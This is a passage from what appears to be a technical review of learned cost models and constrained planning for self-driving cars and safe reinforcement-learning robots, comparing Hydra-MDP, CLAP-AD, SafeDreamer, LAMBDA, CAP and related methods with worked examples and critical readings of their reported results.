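Scoring every combination of path and speed would take too long, so the network first scores paths and speeds separately and keeps the best 20 of each. The heads that predict collisions and the other metrics then score only the 400 resulting combinations. The first step is trained directly on how close each path and speed is to the human driver's, so it could discard an emergency stop that human drivers rarely make in similar-looking scenes before the collision head scores it.

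The table gives results on the first version of NAVSIM, with image networks of the same size.

| Planner | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 97.2 | 89.1 | 76.0 | 80.9 |
| Hydra-MDP, one head for the total | 97.5 | 88.9 | 74.8 | 80.2 |
| Hydra-MDP, separate heads | 97.9 | 91.7 | 77.6 | 83.0 |
| Hydra-MDP, final version | 98.3 | 96.0 | 78.7 | 86.5 |
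| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Separate heads worked better than a single head that predicted the total score, and the single head did slightly worse than imitation alone. Li and colleagues also added a cost function based on the network's own perception outputs to an imitation planner with 4,096 trajectories. This raised the planner's score only from 79.7 to 79.9, whereas learned heads raised it to 82.6.

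Most of the improvement in the table comes from better scores for staying on the road and making progress. Between Hydra-MDP's final version and SparseDriveV2, the total PDMS rose by 5.5 points, but its collision component rose by only 0.2. A high PDMS is therefore weak evidence of good collision prediction, and neither paper measures how often the collision head is wrong.

SparseDriveV2 also did well on Bench2Drive, where it succeeded on 70 per cent of 220 routes in an interactive simulator. But Sun and colleagues trained that version by imitation alone, without any metric heads, so the result provides no evidence about learned safety scores.

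### Query-based cost learning

Much of a cost volume covers places the car cannot reach in time, and Abouelazm and colleagues argue that training on those cells wastes effort. Their planner instead samples 512 trajectories that the car can drive, in 16 groups such as slowing down or turning gently. It also predicts six possible futures for the surrounding traffic, each with a probability. A cost head then gives every trajectory a cost between 0 and 100 for each future and time step.

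For the first second, the planner uses the highest cost across the six futures, and after that it uses the probability-weighted average. In a simplified example with only two futures, a cyclist either rides straight on (probability 0.9, cost 5) or swerves (probability 0.1, cost 80). The planner uses a cost of 80 during the first second and 12.5 later. Using the highest cost for all three seconds is more cautious, but it raised the collision rate on nuScenes from 0.07 to 0.19 per cent.

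The planner then blends the steering and acceleration of the trajectories in each group, giving lower-cost trajectories more weight, and follows the blend from the lowest-cost group. An engineer can also raise costs while the car is driving, for example when a connected traffic light transmits a red status.

Training again teaches the network to give the human trajectory a lower cost than the alternatives. The required gap grows with the distance between the two trajectories and increases sharply if the alternative collides or leaves the road. Abouelazm and colleagues compared this loss with versions of the two earlier losses in the same network. They also measured how well the costs separate safe from unsafe candidates, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an unsafe candidate gets a higher cost than a safe one from the same scene. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than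 guessing.

| Training loss | AUC, nuScenes | AUC, German roads | Collisions, nuScenes | Collisions, German roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Motion Planner style | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.33% | 0.84% |
| ST-P3 style | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| New loss | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.07% | 0.68% |

The German data are 465 recordings from a research car with different cameras, and the planner was not trained further on them. Its AUC was 0.63, meaning that it gave the safe candidate a higher cost than the unsafe one in about 37 per cent of pairs. Yet its chosen plans collided in only 0.68 per cent of cases, compared with 2.73 per cent for SparseDrive, an imitation planner with the same image-processing network. A low collision rate is therefore poor evidence that a planner's costs separate safe trajectories from dangerous ones. Ordinary traffic usually offers many harmless trajectories, and a planner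 that stays close to human driving will often pick one.

Better separation did not always mean fewer collisions either. A loss based only on collisions and leaving the road reached an AUC of 0.87 on nuScenes, but 0.11 per cent of its plans collided. The test contains roughly 6,000 plans, so the difference between 0.07 and 0.11 per cent is only two or three plans.

### Scoring speeds without imitation

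Human drivers in the same situation tend to choose similar paths but different speeds. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) therefore learn the path by imitation but not the speed. Their planning head, CLAP-AD, scores seven speeds between 0 and 12 m/s along the predicted path. Separate heads score each speed for collisions, red lights and stop signs, and a high score means the speed is safe.

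To compute a collision label, the training procedure moves the car along its path at the candidate speed for one to four seconds, depending on the system. It takes the other road users' motion over the same period from the recording and finds the smallest distance $d$ between the car's bounding box and theirs as they move. The label is

$$s_{\text{coll}}=\begin{cases}0 & d\le 0.1\text{ m}\\[2pt] \dfrac{d-0.1}{0.9} & 0.1\text{ m}<d<1\text{ m}\\[2pt] 1 & d\ge 1\text{ m.}\end{cases}$$

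A gap of 0.55 m gives a label of 0.5, which indicates a near miss but does not measure the probability of a crash. The calculation leaves out static objects such as construction barriers because the path is supposed to avoid them. This head has therefore not learned to predict collisions with them when the path is wrong.

The labels for red lights and stop signs depend on how hard the car would have to brake to stop at the line, $v^2/(2d_{\text{stop}})$, where $d_{\text{stop}}$ is the distance to the line. The label is 1 for decelerations up to 2.5 m/s², then falls linearly to 0 at 4 m/s² and stays there. At 20 m from the line, a car travelling at 10 m/s would need to brake at 2.5 m/s² and gets a label of 1, while a car travelling at 12 m/s would need 3.6 m/s² and gets 0.27.

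While driving, the system keeps the speeds that all three heads score above a threshold. It then picks the middle one, or the one closest to any speed the passenger has requested. If no speed passes, it brakes. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues added CLAP-AD to three existing planners and tested them on Bench2Drive, whose driving score combines route completion with penalties for collisions and other violations.

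| Base planner | Driving score before | Driving score after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 45.8 | 74.3 | 16% | 49% |
| VAD | 42.4 | 75.0 | 15% | 47% |
| TFv6 | 94.7 | 92.3 | 82% | 75% |

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. UniAD and VAD learned from an automated driver whose speed varied a lot between similar scenes, whereas TFv6 learned from a consistent rule-based one. That is plausible, and human drivers are also inconsistent. But TFv6 did worse with CLAP-AD in situations where a collision head should help most. Its pass rate fell from 92 to 75 per cent on the emergency-braking routes and from 98 to 78 per cent on the overtaking routes.

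Predicting the new scores was also not enough to improve driving. In a test of UniAD on ten routes, the driving score fell from 45.1 to 40.5 when the original planning head learned to predict the new scores, but rose to 59.4 with a head designed for the purpose. Small differences mean little over so few routes.

The clearest evidence for the collision head comes from navhard, a harder NAVSIM test that continues each scene from new positions with reactive traffic. CLAP-AD raised the second-stage collision component from 79.9 to 90.3 and the overall EPDMS from 31.9 to 38.0. Second-stage progress fell from 89.6 to 78.8, so some of the safety gain probably came from driving more slowly.

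### Traffic that does not react

In all these planners, the predicted harm varies with the car's trajectory, but the forecast for other road users stays the same whichever trajectory the car takes. The Neural Motion Planner and ST-P3 each compute one cost volume for all candidate trajectories, and MP3 likewise predicts occupancy once for all of them. MP3's cost for following distance allows for the vehicle ahead braking hard, but as a fixed assumption rather than a predicted reaction. Abouelazm and colleagues predict six futures instead of one, and use the same six for all 512 trajectories. The heads in Hydra-MDP, SparseDriveV2 and CLAP-AD take the car's own trajectory or speed into account, but they learn from labels in which the other vehicles repeat their recorded motion.

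Collision labels based on recorded traffic can cause false alarms because the recorded cars don't react to the planner. Suppose a car follows 10 m behind the human driver, and both are travelling at 10 m/s. If the planner considers stopping, the recorded follower keeps going and hits the stopped car within a few seconds. A distance-based label would mark stopping as a collision, although a real driver would probably have braked.

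Replaying recorded traffic can also hide collisions. An oncoming driver may have slowed down in the recording because the human driver had already started to turn left. A candidate plan that waits another second before turning still benefits from that slowing in the simulation, but on the road the oncoming driver might not have slowed.

The world models in SafeDreamer and the latent safety filters take the agent's action as an input at every step, so they can represent such reactions if the training data contain them. The reactions are hard to learn from recordings of human driving, because each recording shows how traffic responded to only one action. One planner in Sun and colleagues' comparison, WoTE, evaluates trajectories with a world model and scored 88.3 on the first version of NAVSIM. Predicting reactions could not improve this score, because NAVSIM checks a single four-second trajectory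 while all other road users follow their recorded paths (*S2Planner*, 2026).

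## Planning and training a policy under a cost budget

SafeDreamer has to keep the total cost of a 1,000-step episode within a limit, although its planner predicts only 15 steps ahead. Huang and colleagues built versions that search for a plan before every action and another that trains a policy on trajectories simulated by its world model.

### Searching for a plan within the budget

The search versions add a cost check to PlaNet's planning procedure, which turns it into the constrained cross-entropy method that Wen and Topcu introduced in 2018. The planner starts with a broad normal distribution over sequences of 15 actions and samples 500 of them. The world model rolls out each sequence, the reward and cost heads predict the reward and cost of each imagined step, and a critic estimates the reward beyond the last step.

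The planner keeps the sequences whose predicted cost fits the budget and selects those with the highest predicted reward. As in PlaNet, it refits the distribution to this elite set and samples again. After six rounds, it draws one sequence from the final distribution, and the robot carries out the first action in that sequence. Each decision takes 45,000 imagined steps.

To compare 15 steps with a budget for a whole episode, the planner scales up the predicted cost:

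$$\hat J_C=\frac{L}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,C_\phi(m_{t+k}).$$

The planning horizon is $H=15$ and the episode length is $L=1{,}000$. A sequence passes if $\hat J_C$ is below the budget $b=2$. In this example, a hazard lies between the robot and its goal, and we ignore discounting.

| Plan | Predicted reward | Cost over 15 steps | Scaled to 1,000 steps | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the hazard | 9 | 1 | 67 | No |
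| Close past its edge | 8 | 0.06 | 4 | No |
| Wide arc around it | 6 | 0.015 | 1 | Yes |
| Stay still | 0 | 0.003 | 0.2 | Yes |

The planner chooses the wide arc. A single predicted contact counts as 67, because the formula applies the average cost of the next 15 steps to the rest of the episode. With a budget of 2 per episode, the planner therefore rejects any plan whose cost outputs add up to 0.03 or more, such as one with a 3 per cent chance of a single contact, rather than allowing the robot to touch a hazard twice. The formula also leaves out costs already incurred, so a robot that has touched nothing for 900 steps gets no extra allowance.

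The scaling also magnifies small errors. As the section on cost heads explained, a constant false reading of 0.002 per step is enough to rule out every plan, and with a budget of 0, any constant false reading would be. Keeping the error below 0.002 is hard. A head trained with unsafe steps weighted ten times as heavily as safe ones would output about 0.002 when the true risk was only 0.0002.

### When too few plans fit the budget

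If too few sequences pass, the planner ignores reward for that round and selects the sequences with the lowest predicted cost from the full sample. This moves the distribution towards safer actions, so more sequences may pass in the next round. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same rule in its pseudocode. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) also selects the lowest-cost sequences in this case, but uses each sequence's worst-case cost instead of its average.

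Because of this rule, the robot would not stop if the cost head falsely predicted a cost of 0.002 everywhere. The planner would choose between plans based on tiny differences in predicted cost, and nothing would steer the robot towards its goal.

Sometimes no plan can both satisfy every constraint and complete the task. Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, simulated a point that should stay in a lane and avoid a disc blocking that lane. In 20 runs, the constrained cross-entropy method never violated either constraint, but it never reached the goal. A planner that subtracted equally weighted penalties always reached the goal, but when avoiding the disc was the more important constraint, it violated that constraint in all 20 runs.

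The paper's own method, TierCEM, takes a ranked list of requirements and relaxes the lower-ranked ones first. With progress ranked first and the disc second, it reached the goal every time by leaving the lane. But it was sensitive to its settings. With a somewhat narrower initial distribution, it reached the goal in only 2 of 10 runs.

Roldan Sanchez and colleagues then used a learned world model and learned violation heads on a task where a robot pushes a block. The constrained method left the block 105 pixels from the goal on average and broke each rule on less than 2 per cent of steps. TierCEM got the block to within 58 pixels but left the lane on 66 per cent of steps. With exact measurements and 1,200 samples per round, the constrained method had finished 21 pixels from the goal with almost no violations, and they attribute its worse result here at least partly to a smaller sample. Whether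 stalling counts as a failure depends on the rules, since it is the right outcome when the rule is against hitting people.

### The Lagrange multiplier

Even with better predictions, the planner would still miss hazards just beyond its 15-step horizon. Huang and colleagues also ran the constrained cross-entropy method with the real simulator in place of the world model, so every prediction was exact. It still struggled to stay safe among the moving obstacles of PointButton1, which they attribute to the short horizon and the lack of a safety critic. The simulator was slow, so this planner could try only 150 sequences per round, which may also have hurt its performance.

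One version of SafeDreamer therefore adds a safety critic and a Lagrange multiplier, which is an adjustable price on cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ turns the constrained problem into

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-b\big),$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward and $J_C$ the expected cost. If the policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, and raising $\lambda$ makes the excess more expensive. If the policy stays below the budget, $\lambda$ falls towards 0 and the policy can concentrate on reward.

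The long-run cost estimate $G_t$ combines the cost head with the safety critic $V_c$:

$$G_t=C_\phi(m_t)+\gamma\big[(1-\kappa)V_c(m_{t+1})+\kappa\,G_{t+1}\big],\qquad G_H=V_c(m_H).$$

With $\kappa=0.95$, the estimate relies mainly on the imagined steps and uses the critic for what comes after them. The planner still applies the 15-step check first, without the critic, so the critic's errors cannot affect the check. It then ranks the plans that pass by reward minus $\lambda$ times $G$. Suppose one plan has a reward of 8 and a long-run cost of 30, and another has a reward of 6 and a long-run cost of 5. The planner ranks the first plan higher at $\lambda=0$ but the second higher at $\lambda=0.1$, where the scores are 5 and 5.5.

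SafeDreamer's planner sets $\lambda$ from the cost of real episodes, using the current excess over the budget, a running total of that excess, and any rise in cost since the last episode. It caps $\lambda$ at 0.1. With the published settings, an episode that exceeds the budget by a single contact is enough to raise $\lambda$ to the cap.

A multiplier trades reward against cost at the same rate in every situation. *Learning Reward–Cost Balance in Safe RL via Score-Based World Models* replaces that fixed rate with a learned score. Its planner also filters out unsafe imagined actions first, but ranks the rest with a network trained on comparisons between pairs of long-run outcomes. The comparisons need no human labels, because more reward should always raise the score and more cost should always lower it.

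### Training a policy in imagination

The remaining version of SafeDreamer trains a policy network in imagination, as Dreamer does, which avoids a slow search before every action. Over 15-step rollouts, training rewards the policy for a high return and for varied actions, minus a penalty for cost. With $\Delta=G-b$, the penalty and the new multiplier are

$$\Psi=\lambda\Delta+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2,\qquad \lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda+\mu\Delta,$$

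as long as $\lambda+\mu\Delta$ is not negative. Otherwise the penalty no longer depends on the cost, and the multiplier becomes 0. The weight $\mu$ never decreases. This is the augmented Lagrangian method, and LAMBDA had already used it.

Suppose $\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=1$, and the imagined cost is 5 against a budget of 2. Then $\Delta=3$, the penalty is 4.53, and the multiplier rises to 3.01. If the policy then lowers the imagined cost to 1, the multiplier falls by 1 at each update until it reaches 0. The squared term penalizes large excesses heavily even before the multiplier rises.

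This version can work with a budget of 0 on some tasks, though it then needs more data. A false reading of 0.002 slightly increases the penalty, but in the planner the same reading can rule out every plan.

Online planning earned more reward than the trained policy on PointButton1, perhaps because it could react to moving obstacles. The trained policy did better on PointPush1, where it learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push the box quickly. The planners rarely found this trick, probably because they searched too few action sequences over too short a horizon.

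### SafeDreamer's results

On five camera-based Safety-Gymnasium tasks, SafeDreamer's trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3 per cent less cost. The comparison does not isolate the effect of SafeDreamer's safety components, because Huang and colleagues lowered LAMBDA's budget from 25 to 2 and because LAMBDA uses the world model from the first Dreamer, while SafeDreamer uses the one from DreamerV3. When they varied SafeDreamer's own budget, a lower budget reduced cost but tended to reduce reward too.

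In the skidding test from the section on cost heads, cost was close to zero within 200,000 training steps. In FormulaOne, a camera-based racing task with barriers and fences, SafeDreamer's average cost was 0.43, compared with 56.4 for DreamerV3, and it earned 79 per cent of DreamerV3's reward. In the MetaDrive traffic simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten tests with an average cost of 2.2, while a model-free agent with a fixed penalty for harm arrived 72 per cent of the time with a cost of 14.1. SafeDreamer learned to wait when traffic ahead was dense. However, Huang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same road, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of 20 per cent.

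Huang and colleagues report no miss rate or other accuracy figure for the cost head, and its accuracy can't be reliably inferred from episode cost. Suppose a head misses half of all contacts with moving obstacles but also raises false alarms whenever the robot comes within half a metre of one. The robot would keep its distance, and its episode cost would be 0 despite the head's misses. A high episode cost would not prove that the head was bad either, since the world model might have predicted the wrong path or the horizon might have been too short.

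### Thresholds that follow the policy

A fixed limit also causes problems early in training, when the agent is still unsafe. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) tested the constrained cross-entropy method with several limits in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*. When the cost estimate included a safety critic, low limits stopped the agent from learning. The critic correctly predicted high costs for the early policy, so almost no plan met the limit, and reward began to rise only after the estimates fell below it. Higher limits led to many more violations.

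Without the critic, the planning horizon was only three steps. Even a cost limit of 1 over three steps could allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. Much lower limits kept the agent safe but greatly reduced its reward.

SPOWL takes its reward and cost limits from a policy that it trains to be safe. At each decision, it predicts several outcomes of following this policy and averages their reward and cost. Its planner then searches for action sequences with at least that much predicted reward and no more than that much predicted cost. If the policy's plans average a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.4, a plan with a reward of 12 and a cost of 0.3 meets both limits. The cost limit falls as the policy becomes safer.

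A constant overestimate of cost cancels out in this comparison because it raises the plan's cost and the limit equally. A hazard that the cost predictors miss everywhere has no effect either, because it adds to neither. The limit offers little protection while the policy is unsafe, and Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur early in training.

SPOWL compares the plan's first action with the policy's. It uses the planned action only if the critics predict at least as much reward and no more cost, and otherwise follows the policy. More than 60 per cent of the actions it took came from the plan. Planning alone worked well on tasks with simple movement, while the policy alone learned faster on the four-legged Doggo robot.

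Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with SafeDreamer on seven tasks, using readings such as distances instead of camera images.

| Task | Reward, SPOWL | Cost, SPOWL | Reward, SafeDreamer | Cost, SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 0 |
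| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |

SPOWL earned more reward on all seven tasks, but SafeDreamer had a lower cost on five of them. SPOWL would exceed a strict budget of 2 on PointGoal2 and PointButton1, where SafeDreamer stayed within it but earned much less reward. The AntGoal1 result is not evidence about SafeDreamer's safety methods, because its code needs episodes longer than 16 steps and could not start collecting data. In their own tests, Huang and colleagues had also adapted the readings to make them easier to model, so differences in setup may explain some of SafeDreamer's low rewards.

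### Switching between two policies

SafeDreamer's planner samples hundreds of sequences for each decision. *Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues) uses a single imagined rollout instead. Its agent has a control policy that learns to maximise reward and a safe policy that learns to keep cost low. Before each action, the agent simulates the control policy's next steps in the world model and adds the cost head's predictions to the cost of the current step. If the total exceeds the budget, the safe policy chooses the action.

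This method resembles Recovery RL, but it uses a sum of one-step costs instead of a safety critic. The agent sums costs over the rollout only and doesn't scale the total up to a full episode, so the budget has to be small. With 15 imagined steps and a cost of at most 1 per step, a budget of 25 would never trigger the switch. The rollout also follows only the control policy, so the agent can't use it to check whether the safe policy still has time to avoid the harm.

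A safe policy trained only to avoid cost might stand still. Oseni and colleagues therefore train another network to distinguish the safe policy's actions from the control policy's, and reward the safe policy when this network classifies its actions as the control policy's. The safe policy then keeps pursuing the task where it can.

Oseni and colleagues tested their agent on two simulated tasks in which a robot had to circle without crossing a boundary. They report almost no violations, and the agent overtook model-free methods with as little as a twentieth of the interaction. They did not compare it with SafeDreamer or LAMBDA. A fixed boundary is easier to predict than moving obstacles, so the results are weak evidence of how the agent would perform in harder settings.

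### Cost models for subgoals

Long tasks are difficult for all these planners, because a robot may have to move away from its goal for hundreds of steps to get around a wall. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, from the SPOWL researchers, addresses this with an agent called ITES. A high-level policy picks a nearby subgoal every few steps, and a low-level policy moves the robot there.

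In ITES, a cost model estimates the probability that a subgoal is safe, and the high-level policy learns to pick subgoals with a high estimated probability of being safe. The policy could still choose a safe spot that was hard for the robot to reach because it was behind an obstacle. ITES therefore adds a safety critic with a Lagrange multiplier, which penalises subgoals that lead to high costs later.

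ITES trains its low-level policy on imagined rollouts towards the subgoal. In each rollout, the cost model estimates the safety of one randomly chosen step. Over many rollouts, this improves the average safety of the path. Adding up costs over every imagined step made training less stable. However, a path that is safe on average can still include one very dangerous step. ITES also needs a hand-written mapping from states to subgoals, so it can't use camera images.

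| Task | Cost limit | Success, ITES | Cost, ITES | Success, SafeDreamer | Cost, SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 0% | 13.0 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 0% | 216 |
| Pushing an object | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 0% | 6.7 |

SafeDreamer's low cost in the C-shaped maze came mostly from staying still, so a better comparison for ITES is a hierarchical agent with a multiplier but no imagined safety checks. That agent succeeded about as often as ITES in the maze, but ITES reduced cost violations by 42 per cent. The subgoals therefore probably account for most of the success, and the cost model probably accounts for some of the safety.

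The paper states that ITES met its budget consistently across training runs, but its results in the C-shaped maze cast doubt on this. The cost there was 15.2 with a spread of 17.3. If the spread is the standard deviation over the five runs, at least one run must have exceeded the budget of 25.

The paper also reports that ITES earned more reward than SafeDreamer on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. Its SafeDreamer figures are identical to those in SPOWL's table, so they are not independent evidence. ITES had a cost budget of 40 on these tasks and incurred a cost of 33 on PointGoal1, compared with about 10 for SafeDreamer.

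### Training robot policies on imagined video

*SafeDojo* applies a cost budget to a much larger system. Its vision-language-action policy has 7 billion parameters, the world model that predicts the resulting video has 14 billion, and the safety head that predicts contact has only 1 million. All the collision examples came from simulation, with 750 unsafe recordings for each group of four tasks.

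For each starting scene, the policy proposes 16 trajectories. SafeDojo computes each one's cost as the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. If the head outputs 1 on four steps and 0 elsewhere, the cost is 0.25, which exceeds the budget of 0.2. Averaging over all steps of a 240-step rollout would give only 0.017. If the head outputs 1 on only three steps, SafeDojo's cost is 0.19, so a brief collision can fit the budget.

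SafeDojo then converts the rewards and costs to standard scores within the group of 16 and favours trajectories with a high

$$\hat A_r-\eta\,\hat A_c,$$

where $\hat A_r$ and $\hat A_c$ are the standardised reward and cost, and $\eta$ is the multiplier. A false reading that is the same for all 16 trajectories drops out of $\hat A_c$, though it can still push the average cost over the budget and raise $\eta$. Each update changes $\eta$ by 0.05 times the gap between the average cost and the budget. At an average cost of 0.3, 20 updates would raise it by only 0.1. Since training uses only 20 to 100 updates, the starting value matters a great deal. On one task, safe success was 38 per cent with a starting value of 0.1, 58 per cent with 0.2 and 26 per cent with 0.6.

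With a starting value of 0.3, removing the safety head lowered safe success on the same task from 48 to 38 per cent. The per-task percentages are all even, which suggests 50 episodes each. With so few episodes, a 10-point gap could be chance.

Across 16 simulated tasks with obstacles near the target, SafeDojo completed 53.25 per cent of episodes without a collision, compared with 45.00 per cent for SafeVLA, a model-free method with a safety constraint. With the obstacles moved to positions absent from training, SafeDojo completed 49.62 per cent without a collision and SafeVLA 49.50 per cent. On real robot arms, SafeDojo succeeded safely in 35 of 50 trials and SafeVLA in 18.

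Most of the simulated gain came from completing more tasks. Averaged over the 16 tasks with familiar obstacle positions, SafeDojo avoided collisions in 73 per cent of episodes and SafeVLA in 71 per cent. With new positions, SafeVLA did slightly better, at 76 per cent against SafeDojo's 74. A policy trained in a world model without any safety signal avoided collisions in 64 per cent of episodes with familiar positions, so the safety training probably helped.

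Unlike Huang and colleagues' work, the paper tests its safety head directly, on imagined inputs from episodes not used to train it. The AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.97 across task groups, but the paper gives no miss rate at any threshold.

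## Pessimism about cost when the model is uncertain

SafeDreamer's planner compares a single estimate of each plan's cost with the budget, so it can accept a harmful plan if the world model mispredicts the outcome. Some agents guard against this by being pessimistic, which means they use a high estimate of cost instead of the average one where the model is uncertain.

### Lack of data, randomness and risk

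If a gremlin, one of Safety Gym's moving obstacles, turned left or right at random, no amount of data would let the robot predict its next turn. This is aleatoric uncertainty. If the robot has never driven on a wet floor, its predictions there may be wrong, but a few hours of practice would fix them. This is epistemic uncertainty, which *World Models* (2026) attributes to regions that the training data cover poorly.

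Risk of harm is different from both. The outcome is easy to predict but bad when the robot drives straight at a pillar in full view, and hard to predict but harmless when a gremlin moves at random on the far side of the room.

Designers disagree about how to treat the two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and lack of data. *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) describes a planner that is pessimistic about randomness but optimistic about lack of data, so that it explores where data is scarce. The agents below are mostly pessimistic about lack of data, at least when estimating cost.

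### The argument for pessimism

A planner that uses the highest cost predicted by any of several plausible models should avoid harm that averaging their predictions would hide, if two assumptions hold. The first is that a world model's errors are largest where it has little data. The second is that disagreement between models reveals those places. A single network tends to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, but several networks that fit the same data equally well will usually extrapolate from it differently.

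*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced an agent called CAP, turns this into a bound. Let $u$ be a penalty at least as large as the world model's prediction error at every step. Then

$$J_C(\pi)\;\le\;\hat{\mathbb{E}}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(c_t+\gamma\beta u_t\big)\Big],$$

where $J_C$ is the policy's true discounted cost, $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is an average over imagined rollouts, and $\beta$ reflects how large future costs can get. A policy that keeps the right-hand side within the budget is safe in the real environment. But the bound takes the cost of each state as known, so it doesn't cover a cost head that fails to recognise a hazard. It also depends on $u$ being large wherever the model is wrong, and disagreement between networks may not be.

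### LAMBDA

LAMBDA, the agent that As and colleagues built, compares five versions of its world model. Training five models separately would take a lot of computation, so it collects snapshots of one model's weights during training and fits a normal distribution to them. Each draw from that distribution gives a complete world model that differs slightly from the others. The distribution approximates the posterior, the range of models that remain plausible given the data.

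Each of the five models generates a 15-step rollout from the same starting state with the same policy. Critics estimate the reward and cost beyond the last step. LAMBDA takes the highest of the five reward estimates and, separately, the highest of the five cost estimates. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the estimates are as follows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average | Highest |
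|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 14 | 17 | 18 | 20 | 31 | 20 | 31 |
| Reward | 12 | 15 | 13 | 19 | 11 | 14 | 19 |

Averaged across the models, the policy's cost is within the limit, but LAMBDA uses the cost of 31 and trains the policy to reduce it. It takes the reward of 19 from a different model. LAMBDA is deliberately optimistic about reward because an agent that was pessimistic about everything might never explore enough to learn the task.

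If the five estimates were normally distributed around the true cost, the highest would exceed it by about 1.16 standard deviations on average. With a standard deviation of 5, that is a safety margin of about 6. The margin shrinks as more data bring the models' estimates closer together. It also disappears if all five models fail to predict the same hazard, which is a real possibility when they all come from one training run.

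Yarden As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25. The last column gives the average cost per 1,000 steps over all of training.

| Task | Final reward | Final cost | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
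| DoggoGoal1 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

LAMBDA met the cost limit on all six tasks, and none of the three model-free agents in the comparison did. It needed one or two million steps per task, while the other agents had 10 million, or 100 million on the Doggo task. On PointPush1, LAMBDA stayed within the limit but rarely moved the box to the goal, because the box hid the goal from the camera. It solved the task when the researchers made the box partly transparent.

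During training, however, cost was above 25 on five of the six tasks. The pessimistic estimates were not necessarily too low, because LAMBDA's Lagrange multiplier starts at one millionth, which gives the policy almost no incentive to reduce cost early in training, however high the estimate. Pessimism still didn't make learning safe, and As and colleagues leave safe learning as an open problem.

A test version averaged the five models' rollouts instead of using the highest estimates. Its policies were less safe and earned less reward, and it failed on PointButton1. This is the closest the paper comes to a test of pessimism, but averaging also removed the optimism about reward. A version that was pessimistic about cost and neutral about reward would have separated the two effects.

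Other tests had less to do with uncertainty. Removing the cost penalty left the agent's reward about the same on PointGoal1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1, so safety reduced reward little on those tasks. A planner that used the same world model but no critics did much worse. As and colleagues think it couldn't find goals outside the camera's view, whereas LAMBDA learned to turn on the spot until the goal appeared.

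### CAP's adjustable penalty

CAP adds its penalty to the predicted cost of every imagined step and requires the total to stay within the limit. For small environments with a finite number of states, a formula for $u$ makes the bound hold with high probability. In this formula, $u$ shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of $n$, the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state. In a grid of 64 cells with four actions, at 95 per cent confidence, $u$ is about $8.9/\sqrt{n}$. After 100 tries of one action in one cell, $u$ is still 0.89 before it is multiplied by $\beta$, and a penalty this large can rule out every policy.

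In practice, CAP therefore uses $c+\kappa u$, with a rougher measure for $u$ and an adjustable scale $\kappa$. After each episode, it updates the scale by

$$\kappa_{\text{new}}=\max\big(0,\;\kappa+\alpha(J_C-C)\big),$$

where $J_C$ is the real cost of the episode, $C$ is the limit and $\alpha$ is a step size. If the agent exceeds the limit, unfamiliar actions become more expensive. If it stays below, they become cheaper. SafeDreamer's Lagrange multiplier responds to the same feedback but raises the price of all predicted cost. CAP's scale has no effect where $u$ is zero, so it can't correct a hazard that every network misses in the same way.

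In 100 random grid worlds, CAP never broke the cost limit during training and learned a close to optimal policy. The same agent without a penalty broke the limit most often. Every fixed penalty scale also led to violations, since a value that suited one grid was too low or too high for another.

CAP's results on harder tasks were more mixed. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit, CAP exceeded the limit in about 2 of 100 training episodes. A model-free agent with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded it in 108 of 1,000 and ended with a similar reward. In the racing game, where the limit on skidding was zero, CAP still skidded in 93 of 200 episodes, though its final cost was only 0.4. CAP variants with a scale of 0 or 0.1 often exceeded the limits, and a scale of 10 stopped the agent from learning either task.

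### Counting the unfamiliar as a failure

The latent safety filters described earlier can be too optimistic about situations missing from their data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a simulated car. When the car drove into a region the data didn't cover, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a familiar, safe position, so the prediction did not trigger the filter.

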